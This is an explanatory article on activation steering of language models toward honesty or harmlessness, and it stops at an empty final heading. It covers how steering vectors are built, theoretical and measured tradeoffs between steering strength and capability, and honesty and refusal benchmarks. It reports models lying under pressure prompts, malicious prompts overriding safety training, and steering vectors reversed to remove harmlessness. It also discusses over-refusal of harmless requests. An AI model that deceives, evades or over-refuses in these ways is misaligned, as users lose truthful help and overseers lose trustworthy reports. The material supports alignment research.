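# Capability and coherence costs of steering language models toward honesty or harmlessness

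## What activation steering is and how its strength is set

Activation steering is a method for changing a language model's behaviour while the model runs. A language model computes each next word from long lists of numbers, and steering adds another list, called the steering vector, partway through that computation. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not change, so an operator can turn steering off or adjust its strength at any time. Researchers have used it to make models admit mistakes, refuse dangerous requests and flatter users less.

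Much of the interest in steering comes from AI safety. Developers train their models to be honest and to refuse harmful requests, but a malicious prompt can get around that training, and later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) can weaken it even when the new data are harmless. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) proposes steering as a correction applied while the model is running, whatever caused the misbehaviour. However, the activations that represent honesty or harmlessness also represent grammar, facts and the context of the conversation, so steering too strongly can degrade all of these.

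### Layers, activations and the residual stream

Nearly every current language model is a transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, which is a list of 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL (2019) and several thousand in larger models. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers. The vectors that the model computes in these layers are its activations.

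A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the token's vector. Each reads a copy of it, rescaled to a standard size, and adds its own output to the original. With h for the vector that enters the layer, N for the rescaling, A for attention and F for the feed-forward network, the layer computes

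m = h + A(N(h))

next h = m + F(N(m))

Every layer reads from and adds to this running vector, which is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector once more and converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores determine each token's probability of coming next.

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a vector inserted at layer 20 remains in the stream through to the output. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) write the steered result as the sum of the original stream, the inserted vector and a remainder, which contains every change the insertion causes in later layers. The operator chooses the inserted vector but has no direct control over the remainder.

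Steering also assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model encodes high-level concepts as directions in activation space. Under this hypothesis, moving activations along one direction should make the output more honest, and moving them the opposite way should make it less honest. The evidence is good for some concepts and poor for others, which is one reason to test each vector separately.

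### Building a steering vector

To create contrasting examples, Herbster and colleagues first wrote 50 scenarios in which a model has made a specific mistake in an earlier session, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user now asks about it. The model answers each question twice, under instructions that are identical except for the last one, which tells it either to report truthfully or to deflect. The researchers record the residual stream at one layer during each answer and average it over the answer's tokens to get one vector per answer.

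A toy model with only three numbers per token shows the arithmetic. Suppose it answers two questions, each once honestly and once dishonestly, with these averaged activations:

| | Honest answer | Dishonest answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (14, 21, 14) | (11, 16, 15) | (3, 5, −1) |
| Question 2 | (16, 17, 18) | (13, 14, 17) | (3, 3, 1) |
| Average | (15, 19, 16) | (12, 15, 16) | (3, 4, 0) |

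The steering vector v is the average difference, (3, 4, 0), and its length is √(9 + 16) = 5. The third number varies from answer to answer, but not consistently with honesty, so its differences average to zero. Any other consistent difference between the two groups, such as tone or answer length, would also remain in v.

To steer, the operator multiplies v by a strength α and adds the result to the residual stream at the same layer:

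h' = h + αv

Suppose the current token's activation in a new conversation is h = (12, 15, 16), exactly the dishonest average. With α = 1 it becomes (15, 19, 16), the honest average. With α = 2 it becomes (18, 23, 16), as far past the honest average as h was short of it. With α = −1 it becomes (9, 11, 16), even further from the honest average than h was. Uniform steering makes the same addition at every token, whether or not that token needed correcting.

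In practice, methods vary at each step. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, use multiple-choice questions that end in an answer letter, A or B. The two versions of a prompt differ only in that letter, and the researchers take activations only at that position. Researchers also find the direction in ways other than subtraction alone. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, mostly take the differences between paired activations, scale them to equal length and compute their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. Herbster and colleagues train a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to tell honest from dishonest activations, and use the direction in which its output changes fastest.

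A direction that separates two groups well may still steer a model poorly. For the concept of utility (how pleasant a situation is), *Representation Engineering* compared several ways of finding a direction in a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The direction from logistic regression classified most accurately, but adding it hardly changed the model's output. The difference of means did best overall across the tests. Herbster and colleagues changed behaviour with a classifier's direction, but theirs was close to the difference of means at every layer. The difference of means is therefore a sensible default, though only a steering test can show that a direction works.

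Activation steering took its present form in 2023. Earlier researchers had used gradient descent to search for each steering vector separately. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced a simpler technique, Activation Addition, which subtracts the activations for one prompt, such as "Hate", from those for another, such as "Love", and adds the difference to the residual stream. Li, Patel and colleagues independently developed *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which shifts the outputs of a limited number of attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer, to make answers more truthful. *Representation Engineering* followed with a wider set of ways to read and control concepts, including honesty and harmfulness. Panickssery and colleagues then developed Contrastive Activation Addition, which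 averages the difference in activations over hundreds of prompt pairs to reduce noise, and applied it to chat models that already had safety training.

### Honesty, truthfulness and harmlessness

*Representation Engineering* distinguishes truthfulness, which means avoiding false statements, from honesty, which means saying what the model represents as true. A model can have either property without the other. If it learned a wrong date in training and repeats it, it is honest but not truthful. If it tries to deceive but has its facts wrong, it may say something true while being dishonest. Steering toward honesty cannot supply facts the model lacks, but it can help when the model has the right answer and gives a different one.

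Honesty vectors usually come from instructing a model to be honest or to lie. *Representation Engineering* has the model produce true statements under the prompt "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world", and again with "a dishonest person". The resulting direction distinguished the two conditions in over 90% of held-out examples. It also responded when a model merely wrote about the consequences of lying, so it partly reflects the topic of deception and not only the act. Herbster and colleagues use scenarios that come closer to the definition. The prompt states what the model did wrong, so a false or evasive answer can hardly be due to ignorance, and the researchers count omission as dishonesty.

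For truthfulness, the contrast is between true and false answers, which *Inference-Time Intervention* takes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Many studies of honesty steering also report their gains on TruthfulQA, although it measures truthfulness rather than honesty, since it checks answers against the facts and not against what the model represents. There is still some reason to expect honesty steering to raise TruthfulQA scores. On the hardest multiple-choice version, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored 29.9% under standard scoring, while a direction that *Representation Engineering* read from the model's activations picked the right answer up to 69.8% of the time. The activations therefore held information about the right answer that standard scoring did not capture. The paper attributes most of that gap to dishonesty. A milder explanation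 is that standard scoring favors the most probable text, and misconceptions are common in text.

Harmlessness means not producing content or help that causes harm, and researchers often measure it as refusal of harmful requests. They have derived steering directions for it from two different contrasts. *Representation Engineering* compared 64 harmful instructions with 64 benign ones in Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, to get a direction for how harmful a request is. Adding this direction makes the model treat a request as more harmful. Panickssery and colleagues instead compared refusing and non-refusing answers to the same question to get a direction for refusal, which makes the model more likely to refuse any request when added. Both directions can lead to over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests.

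### Units of steering strength

Steering coefficients from different papers cannot be compared directly, because the coefficient multiplies something different in each. *Representation Engineering* steers Llama 2 toward truthful answers with a coefficient of 0.25. Panickssery and colleagues use 1 and 2, Turner and colleagues typically stay below 15, *Inference-Time Intervention* settles on 15, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues go up to 200 to test extreme steering. The highest of these coefficients is 800 times the lowest, but this does not mean that it steers 800 times as strongly.

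In the toy model, take the push from α = 2, which adds (6, 8, 0) and has length 10. The same push has a different coefficient in each unit:

| What the coefficient multiplies | Length of one unit | Coefficient for this push |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference of means | 5 | 2 |
| Unit vector (same direction, length 1) | 1 | 10 |
| Gap between the two groups along the direction | 5 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of the four activations along the direction | about 2.6 | about 3.8 |

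The activation before steering, (12, 15, 16), has length 25, so in every row the push amounts to 40% of the activation's length.

The raw difference and the gap agree here because the direction runs straight from one average to the other. Herbster and colleagues measure the gap along a classifier's direction, which may differ slightly. If that direction were (0, 1, 0), the averages would be only 4 apart along it, and a push of length 10 would have a coefficient of 2.5. The advantage of their convention is that α = 1 always means one full separation between honest and dishonest answers. *Inference-Time Intervention* measures the push in standard deviations instead. Panickssery and colleagues scale their vectors to a common length across behaviours, so a multiplier of 1 gives the same size of push for refusal as for hallucination.

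They leave the differences between layers alone because the residual stream generally gets longer as it passes through a model. In GPT-2-XL, its length grows by about 4.5% per layer over most of the stack, or nearly fivefold between layers 5 and 41. A push of length 10 that is 40% of the activation's length at an early layer could be 8% at a late one. A raw difference of means tends to grow along with the activations, which partly makes up for this, but a unit vector does not. Comparing layers at one fixed coefficient on a unit vector therefore also means comparing pushes of different relative strength.

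Steering strength also depends on how many parts of the model are steered. *Representation Engineering* applies its coefficient of 0.25 at eight layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, every third layer from the eighth onward. The coefficient multiplies a difference that is recomputed for each input. *Inference-Time Intervention* applies its shift of 15 standard deviations to 48 attention heads. Panickssery and colleagues steer one layer, at every token after the user's prompt.

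To compare two experiments, a reader needs the length of the added vector, the typical length of the activations it is added to, and the layers and tokens that receive it. The vector's length as a share of the activations' length measures how large the disturbance is. Its length as a multiple of the gap between the groups measures how far the push moves the model past the honest answers it gives without steering. A careful report gives both figures, because a 40% push equals two gaps in the toy example but would equal ten if the groups were only 1 apart.

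Early users of the method soon found that steering strength has an upper limit. Panickssery and colleagues tried a wider range of multipliers, saw that the larger ones degraded the model's open-ended answers, and narrowed the range. Using a simplified model, Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive a "sweet spot" of strengths that make the wanted words more likely without collapsing the output onto a few tokens. Herbster and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring that steering bring the honesty of a model under a malicious prompt back to about the level it shows under a good prompt, with almost no loss of coherence. For models that people use, the practical question is whether any strength meets that standard for honesty or harmlessness while leaving the model able to do its work.

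## Why stronger steering damages a model

Steering strength controls both the change an operator wants and the disturbance to everything else the model does. If both grew at the same rate, weak steering would offer no better tradeoff than strong steering. The case for steering therefore depends on the wanted change growing quickly at low strength while the damage grows slowly. There is a mathematical argument for this pattern, and measurements support it fairly well, although the proof establishes less than it first appears to.

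### A linear gain and a quadratic loss

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*. They analyse the last step of the model's computation, which turns the final activation into a score for each possible next token. They define behaviour, B, as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, so B ranges from −1 to +1. Helpfulness, P, is the probability that the model correctly answers a question unrelated to the behaviour.

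Their first theorem puts a floor under behaviour at steering strength r:

B(r) ≥ tanh(Δλ·r + arctanh B₀)

- B₀ is behaviour without steering.
- λ is the distance the final activation moves per unit of strength.
- Δ is the margin, the smallest lead in score that a move of length 1 gives any aligned token over any misaligned one.
- tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to +1 and is nearly straight in the middle. Its inverse, arctanh, makes the floor equal B₀ when r is zero.

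The second theorem puts a ceiling on helpfulness:

P(r) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀)·α(1 − ε)(1 + (λσβ)²r²/2))

- P₀ is the probability of a correct answer without steering.
- ε is the share of probability that lies outside the T most likely tokens, which the theorem ignores.
- σ is the standard deviation of the random score changes that a move of length 1 causes among those T tokens.
- β is an average of these changes after rescaling them to a standard deviation of 1. Wolf and colleagues put it at about 0.8.
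- α measures how evenly the wrong answers divide into those that gain on the correct answer and those that lose to it. It is not the steering strength, which is r here.

The ceiling holds with probability 1 − 2/T. Otherwise, the correct answer either gains on all the competing answers or loses ground to all of them.

Behaviour grows linearly because steering makes every aligned token more likely relative to every misaligned one, so the changes add up. On an unrelated question the changes are random and mostly cancel. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 80% and a single wrong answer 20%. Steering multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by eˣ on half of such questions and divides them by eˣ on the other half. With x = 0.5, the probability of a correct answer falls to 70.8% on one half and rises to 86.8% on the other, for an average loss of 1.2 points. With x = 1, the probabilities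 are 59.5% and 91.6%, and the average loss is 4.4 points. Doubling x nearly quadruples the loss because the loss is roughly quadratic in x. As x grows further, the average approaches 50%, the score from random guessing between two answers. On an exam with four options it would approach 25%.

To illustrate both bounds, suppose a model starts out misaligned (B₀ = −0.5) and answers correctly 80% of the time, with Δλ = 0.5, λσβ = 0.4 and ε = 0. The proofs differ from the published bounds in two ways that change the results. The proof of the behaviour floor has Δλ/2 where the published theorem has Δλ. The published ceiling allows α to be as high as 1, but α's definition in the proof limits it to 0.5.

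| Strength r | Behaviour floor, as published | Behaviour floor, as proved | Accuracy ceiling, α = 1 | Accuracy ceiling, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.47 |

The published floor and the ceiling with α = 1 illustrate the trade-off that Wolf and colleagues describe. A moderate push makes the model mostly aligned and lowers accuracy by about seven points, while a push four times as strong adds little alignment and removes most of the accuracy. The corrected figures are much weaker. At r = 2.5, they guarantee only that aligned answers are slightly more common than misaligned ones. The ceiling there is 0.84, which is above the model's original accuracy, so it gives no information about damage. It becomes informative only when r passes about 3.5.

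Even a tight upper bound on accuracy could not prove that weak steering does little harm, because a model that got every question wrong would also satisfy the bound. That claim therefore has to be supported by measurements.

Wolf and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 2 13B. They steered the base model toward harmlessness and away from racism, and steered the chat version, which already had safety training, in the opposite directions. They averaged behaviour scores over responses to 100 harmful instructions or 100 racist statements. In all four cases, a steering strength of 2.5 was enough to move the average score across zero in the intended direction. They then applied the same vectors while the model answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, using 100 questions each from international law, medical genetics and high school computer science. The probability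 of the correct answer was highest near zero strength, fell slowly at first, with a modest loss at 2.5, and ended near 25%. The chat model's scores on programming problems also peaked near zero and fell with stronger steering in either direction.

These curves support the idea of a useful range at low strength, at least for this model. A loss of one or two points would matter in a deployed system, but 100 questions per subject is a small sample for detecting it.

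The S-shaped behaviour curves support the theorem less than they appear to. For the harmful instructions, the researchers always took the model's most likely next token, so each instruction tends to switch abruptly at a particular strength. The average over 100 instructions looks smooth because they switch at different strengths. An operator who picks a moderate strength should therefore expect complete success on some prompts and no effect on others. The curves are also steeper than the published formula predicts. Fitting the formula to them requires a Δλ between 0.5 and 3, whereas direct measurement gave 0.1 to 0.4, and correcting the missing factor of two widens the gap. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a lower bound on behaviour, but that bound would be a poor guide to choosing a strength.

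The theorems also depend on two assumptions that may fail in practice. One, needed for the behaviour floor, is that steering raises the probability of every aligned token relative to every misaligned one. This is hard to satisfy because a word like "I" can begin either a refusal or a compliant answer. Wolf and colleagues checked only the average gap between two groups of tokens, although the theorem depends on the worst pair. Their groups were the 40 most likely tokens with steering and the 40 most likely without it, which made a gap almost inevitable. A relaxed version of the theorem allows some misplaced tokens, but it holds only up to a limited steering strength because steering can make those tokens more likely too. It therefore loses the strict version's guarantee that strong enough steering will produce an aligned response to any malicious prompt. Behaviours also differ in how well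 they fit the assumption. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering works better when the positive and negative activations for a behaviour are further apart.

The accuracy ceiling holds only if steering acts as random noise on unrelated questions. Wolf and colleagues found support for this assumption: pooled over many questions, the score changes among the ten most likely tokens were roughly bell-shaped, and their spread grew in proportion to steering strength. Other evidence suggests that steering also has systematic effects. *Angular Steering* (2025) describes a method that rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector. The method preserved benchmark accuracy at most angles, but in one range of angles accuracy fell on every benchmark, which the paper attributes to a competing feature in the same plane. Effects that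 all point the same way do not cancel, so they could cause a linear loss even at low strength. Harmlessness steering seems especially vulnerable to this because many medical and security questions are related to harm, and a push toward refusal would lower the probability of every substantive answer to them.

### What happens to individual tokens

Sorting tokens into aligned and misaligned groups hides what happens inside each group. Taimeskhanov and colleagues work it out token by token in their simplified model, where each concept is a separate set of tokens and the model has learned its training data perfectly. Here α again means steering strength. Steering multiplies the probability of each token z by exp(αM(z)) and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

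p(z after steering) = p(z)·exp(αM(z)) / [sum of p(z′)·exp(αM(z′)) over all tokens z′]

M(z) measures how typical a token is of the concept. It is the token's average log-probability after contexts that show the concept, minus its average log-probability after the contrasting contexts.

Suppose an operator steers toward refusal and the reply can begin in three ways. "Sure" has M = 0, "Sorry" has M = 1 and "Unfortunately" has M = 2. The formula gives:

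| Strength α | "Sure" | "Sorry" | "Unfortunately" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| 2.25 | 34% | 32% | 34% |
| 3 | 13% | 27% | 60% |
| 6 | under 1% | 2% | 98% |

The probability of "Sorry" rises until α = 2.25, then falls as "Unfortunately" takes its place. Most tokens rise and fall this way as α increases, each peaking when its M equals the average M of the steered distribution. But tokens with the highest M keep rising, and those with the lowest keep falling.

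The combined probability of the two refusals rises at every step, from 10% to almost 100%. A test that only counted refusals would show steady improvement even as the model's choice of words narrowed to one. When the choice narrows this way at every position in a reply, the text becomes repetitive.

The strength at which "Sorry" peaks also depends on the prompt. If another prompt gave "Unfortunately" a probability of 0.1% and "Sure" 90.9% before steering, "Sorry" would peak at a strength of about 3.4 instead of 2.25. A fixed strength will therefore push the model well past the peak on some prompts and barely affect it on others.

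The same model yields an estimate of the damage to ordinary text. Cross-entropy is the average surprise per token when a model predicts a text. For small α, Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that it rises by

½α² × (average variance of M over the model's possible next tokens)

This loss is also quadratic, but for a different reason than the cancelling noise in Wolf's theory. It is quadratic because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest cross-entropy it can reach on its training data, and a smooth curve is flat at its lowest point. The variance term shows that a vector raises cross-entropy more when it separates the plausible next tokens sharply, and hardly at all when it affects them all alike. Some of the measured increase may be intended, since a model steered away from a popular misconception will predict web text less well wherever that text repeats the misconception.

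At extreme steering strengths, a real transformer's output barely depends on the prompt. The added vector is much larger than everything else in the residual stream, so after the model's final rescaling, the result points almost entirely along the steering direction. As strength increases further, the next-token probabilities approach a fixed distribution and cross-entropy levels off.

The researchers tested these predictions on eleven models with between 9 million and 8 billion parameters, using 12 concepts. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy consistently rose as steering strength moved away from zero in either direction, then leveled off at high strength. Token probabilities rose and fell as predicted at middle and late layers, but at early layers the tokens that came to dominate were often unrelated to the concept.

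As steering strength increased, the share of replies that a judge model marked as showing the concept usually followed an S-curve. The curves were less regular for harder concepts such as lying than for joy, and some dipped partway. At certain strengths, the most likely token was a punctuation mark. In one model steered toward evil, the judge also counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, which inflated the score at lower strengths.

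Lying is the concept closest to honesty in these tests. At a strength of 200, the most likely tokens for lying included "absurd", "thieves" and "truth", which relate more to deception than to lies. Honesty does not correspond to a fixed set of words, and the researchers acknowledge that abstract concepts rarely do. Their simplified model also omits the later layers, where steering can change which earlier tokens attention reads. Its account of collapsing vocabulary is convincing, but it cannot predict how much honesty a given strength will produce.

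### Leaving the region that later layers can decode

Another explanation is that the damage occurs in those later layers. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model's activations normally stay in or near a limited region, often called a manifold, and that later layers learn to process only activations from there. On this account, weak steering keeps activations close to the region, but strong steering produces activations unlike any that occurred in training, and the later layers decode them badly.

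To study this, they separate a model's preference for a concept from its utility, meaning its ability to produce a coherent and relevant answer of any kind. Each question comes with two reference answers, A₊, which shows the concept, and A₋, which shows its opposite. From the probabilities the model gives them, the researchers compute two log-odds:

preference = log[P(A₊) / P(A₋)]

utility = log[(P(A₊) + P(A₋)) / (1 − P(A₊) − P(A₋))]

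If the model gives A₊ a probability of 0.10 and A₋ 0.30, preference is −1.10 and utility is −0.41. If steering swaps the two probabilities, preference becomes +1.10 and utility does not change, so the operator gets the behaviour without damaging the model. If steering instead lowers them to 0.03 and 0.01, preference is again +1.10 but utility drops to −3.18.

In that last case, 96% of the probability has gone to other answers, and the formula does not distinguish gibberish from a good answer in different words. The measure therefore counts valid but different answers as losses. This matters little when a question has only two sensible answers, but it can matter a great deal in open-ended writing, where most requests have many good replies. Honesty steering would be hard to measure this way, because a model that starts adding a frank admission to its replies may move away from both reference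 answers while its replies improve.

The researchers tested Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on psychopathy, power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering. Preference typically rose almost linearly at low steering strength, then bent, then levelled off. Utility peaked near zero strength, declined as steering grew stronger in either direction, and eventually settled at a lower level. Scaling up changes to the models' weights in the same way gave similar curves, so the trade-off is not limited to activation steering.

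Xu and colleagues explain both curves with a single idea, a validity factor D that falls as the activation leaves its normal region. With m for steering strength:

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

preference = (am + c)·D(m) + b

utility = u·D(m) + b′

Here m₀ is the strength at which the steered activation is closest to the normal region, L sets how far the activation can go before validity drops, and p sets how steeply validity drops. The constant a measures how closely the steering vector aligns with the preference. The other letters are constants fitted to the data.

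With m₀ = 0, L = 100, p = 1, a = 1 and b = c = 0, D falls from 0.96 at a strength of 2 to 0.50 at 10 and 0.20 at 20, while preference goes from 1.9 to 5.0 and then 4.0. Preference rises almost in proportion to strength up to about 2 and peaks at 10. Beyond that, stronger steering weakens the behaviour it was meant to produce. With p = 0.5, preference would level off instead of falling. Utility has no term that grows with m, so it only rises and falls with D.

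These formulas usually explain over 95% of the variation in the measured curves. They are also very flexible, since the preference curve has nine adjustable numbers and the utility curve has eight, including separate values of m₀, L and p for positive and negative strengths. A better test is to fit the curves on one set of questions and predict the results on another. In that test, the utility predictions for steering vectors explained at least 96% of the variation in 17 of 18 settings and 37% in the other. The preference predictions were less reliable, and in one setting they did worse than guessing the average. The utility curve is therefore fairly predictable, but its shape alone does not show that activations have left a manifold. Xu and colleagues use the curve to infer how far activations are from the manifold and do not measure that distance, and many other causes could produce a similar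 decline.

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) traces how layers transform simple curves drawn through activation space. It found that natural activations lie in basins, regions into which the layers pull nearby activations. This would explain why a model can tolerate a small steering change, since later layers partly correct it. The paper also found that steering moves activations from one basin to another, so a large change may move an activation into a different region that the model can still decode.

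Adding a large vector usually makes an activation longer than normal, which may cause some of the damage, but turning the activation too far from its usual direction also appears to do harm. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) found that the steering effect levelled off with strength while perplexity and repetition got sharply worse, and its method rescales each steered activation to its original length as a safeguard. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) varied the length and direction of activations separately. At high strength, keeping the length strictly fixed could greatly increase perplexity and reduce capability, so added length cannot be the whole cause. Letting the length grow modestly lowered perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8, with little change in the steering effect.

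A single validity factor also seems too simple an explanation. *Steering at the Source* (2026) examined persona steering in Qwen2.5-7B and found that losses in knowledge and fluency did not predict when coherence would collapse. If one factor governed all three, they should decline together. Coherence also collapsed earlier and more steeply when the model was steered toward an extreme persona than when it was steered toward neutral behaviour. If honesty works the same way, returning a deceptive model to ordinary honesty should do less damage than making an honest model unusually candid.

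### A different strength can steer a different behaviour

Changing a steering vector's strength can change which behaviour the model shows, whereas in the cases so far it changed only how much of the behaviour appeared. Hewitt (2026) demonstrates this in a note, *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. He trained one vector that steers a language model for a different task at each of four strengths, and not for the other three. One of the tasks is to write with negative sentiment. In a second experiment, he trained two vectors that each steer for their own task, but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task.

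This is possible because the later layers do not respond in proportion to their input. A unit in a feed-forward network may output almost nothing until its input passes a threshold, so a push of length 10 can activate units that a push of length 5 does not. Neither Wolf's theorems nor Taimeskhanov's simplified model accounts for a vector whose target changes with strength. Wolf's theorems assume that the final activation moves in proportion to strength, at least when the push is small, and Taimeskhanov's model gives each token a single M that applies at every strength.

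One natural objection is that Hewitt deliberately trained his vectors to produce this behaviour, using gradient descent, whereas an honesty vector usually comes from subtracting average activations. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are odd objects too, and that vectors trained by gradient descent often steer better and preserve more quality. He invites anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define a "natural" vector precisely. His examples prove that a model can treat one direction in several ways, but they do not show how often an ordinary honesty vector behaves like this. He also accepts that some directions may be linear.

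Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, compared ordinary steering vectors for 950 concepts with the output of sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into many components, few of which are active at once. If a vector represented its concept, the matching component should be prominent in it. Across four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, that component was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. The autoencoders may partly explain this result, because their components need not match the concepts the model uses. Still, a vector that changes behaviour in the right direction may do so through a mechanism that has little to do with the concept it is named after.

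Success with honesty steering at one strength is weak evidence that it will work at another. A vector that makes a model admit its real mistakes at one setting might make it admit to mistakes it didn't make at a higher setting, and a multiple-choice exam probably wouldn't detect the change. Operators need to test the target behaviour again at the exact strength they plan to use.

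## How to measure the gain and the damage

To measure the gain from steering, an operator needs scores from the same model in at least three conditions. Herbster and colleagues start with a malicious baseline, in which the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) tells the model to deceive and nobody steers it. Their aligned baseline has a system prompt that asks for good behaviour, again without steering. They then steer the model under the malicious prompt and see how far its score moves from the malicious baseline toward the aligned one. Results from different tests are easiest to compare as a share of that gap:

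share of gap closed = (steered score − malicious baseline) / (aligned baseline − malicious baseline)

Suppose a model scores 20 out of 100 for honesty under the malicious prompt, 80 under the aligned prompt and 65 with steering. Steering has closed 45 of the 60 points between the two prompts, or 75% of the gap. If the model had scored 100 under the aligned prompt, the same 45 points would have closed only 56%. This percentage is unstable when the gap is small. With baselines of 70 and 75, a random change of two points in the steered score moves it by 40 percentage points, so reports should always give the three scores alongside the percentage.

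A fourth condition, steering the model under the aligned prompt, is also useful. It measures how much steering damages conversations that need no correction, which are most of the conversations in a deployed system. If the misbehaviour comes from fine-tuning instead of a prompt, the model before that fine-tuning can serve as the well-behaved reference.

### Tests of honesty and truthfulness

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty separately from knowledge. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false. Separately, the evaluator asks about the same proposition three times in neutral terms, adds two indirect questions if the question is yes-or-no, and treats consistent answers as the model's belief. A judge model identifies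 the position in each reply, and a program compares the positions. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the belief.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes six types of example. In two, the model is pressed to lie, either about well-known facts or about facts in the system prompt. In the other four, it is asked to stand by an earlier falsehood, make up statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or write disinformation.

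The MASK score is 100% minus the share of lies. Evasions, refusals and inconsistent beliefs do not count as lies, so very different models can get the same score:

| | States its belief | Evades or has no clear belief | Lies | MASK score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 40% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Steered, more candid | 70% | 20% | 10% | 90% |
| Steered, more evasive | 30% | 60% | 10% | 90% |

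In practice, many examples fall in the middle column. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of examples, so it scored 73.4%, but none of the models that Ren and colleagues show was explicitly honest in more than 46%. At least 27 points of Claude's score therefore came from evasion or the lack of a clear belief.

This scoring rule is a particular problem for steering. A vector that makes a model refuse more will raise its score on the disinformation examples without making it more honest, which an operator can expose by reporting all three shares. Damage can also raise the score, because a confused model answers the neutral questions inconsistently and then has no belief to contradict. An operator can avoid this by asking the neutral questions with steering turned off.

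MASK also covers only false statements, not the omission of true ones. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compared MASK's labels with those of a judge that read the whole conversation, including the system prompt, and found low agreement. The judge often found lies in conversations that MASK labels honest, and when the researchers checked by hand, they frequently agreed with the judge. They consider this less serious when MASK is used to compare how often different models lie, as it is in a steering study. It becomes serious if steering replaces outright lies with misleading statements about something other than the proposition MASK tests.

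The automatic labels also contain ordinary errors. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones in 86.4% of cases. If lies and non-lies were mislabelled at the same rate, a true drop of 20 points in the lying rate would appear as a drop of about 15.

TruthfulQA compares answers with the facts, so one model can score higher than another because it knows more, not because it is more honest. In a comparison of 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy on MASK's neutral questions rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Steering adds no facts, so comparing a model with and without steering avoids this problem. In the version with written answers, "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so a separate rating for informativeness is needed to detect models that avoid answering. Because the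 questions invite misconceptions, a vector that favours unpopular answers could also score well. Testing the vector on questions whose popular answer is correct would reveal this.

Asking a model about its own honesty is a poor substitute for either test. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the same steering to four open-weight models as they answered questionnaires about risk and as they performed risk-taking tasks. The directions that controlled the models' answers were largely separate from those that controlled their behavior. Honesty may differ from risk-taking, but a vector that makes a model describe itself as honest could leave its lying unchanged.

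### Judge scores and refusal tests

For open-ended replies, researchers usually have a second language model, called a judge, rate each reply. Herbster and colleagues use GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight reasoning model, to rate honesty and coherence separately on a scale from 0 to 100. Each of their 112 test scenarios includes a record of what the model must disclose. Without such a record, a judge can easily mistake an apologetic tone for candour. To catch false confessions, an operator also needs scenarios in which the model has nothing to admit.

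A judge that agrees with human raters on normal replies may be less reliable on damaged ones, so judges need checking on steered text in particular. In Taimeskhanov's experiments, for example, the judge's scores for evil were inflated. One way to check is to hand-label a few dozen steered replies at each strength under consideration, which takes little work.

Refusal tests present harmful requests and count how many the model refuses. The simplest method is to search for phrases such as "I can't help with that", but this wrongly counts replies that open with an apology and then provide the instructions as refusals. If every reply without usable instructions counts as harmless, a model that produces gibberish would get a perfect score. A judge should therefore sort replies into clear refusals, harmful help and everything else.

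A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on harmful ones, so the test also needs a set of harmless requests that resemble them on the surface, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. If steering raises refusals from 60% to 95% on the harmful set and from 2% to 40% on the harmless set, it has made the model more reluctant by about the same amount on both, and no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

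### Effects that reverse between inputs

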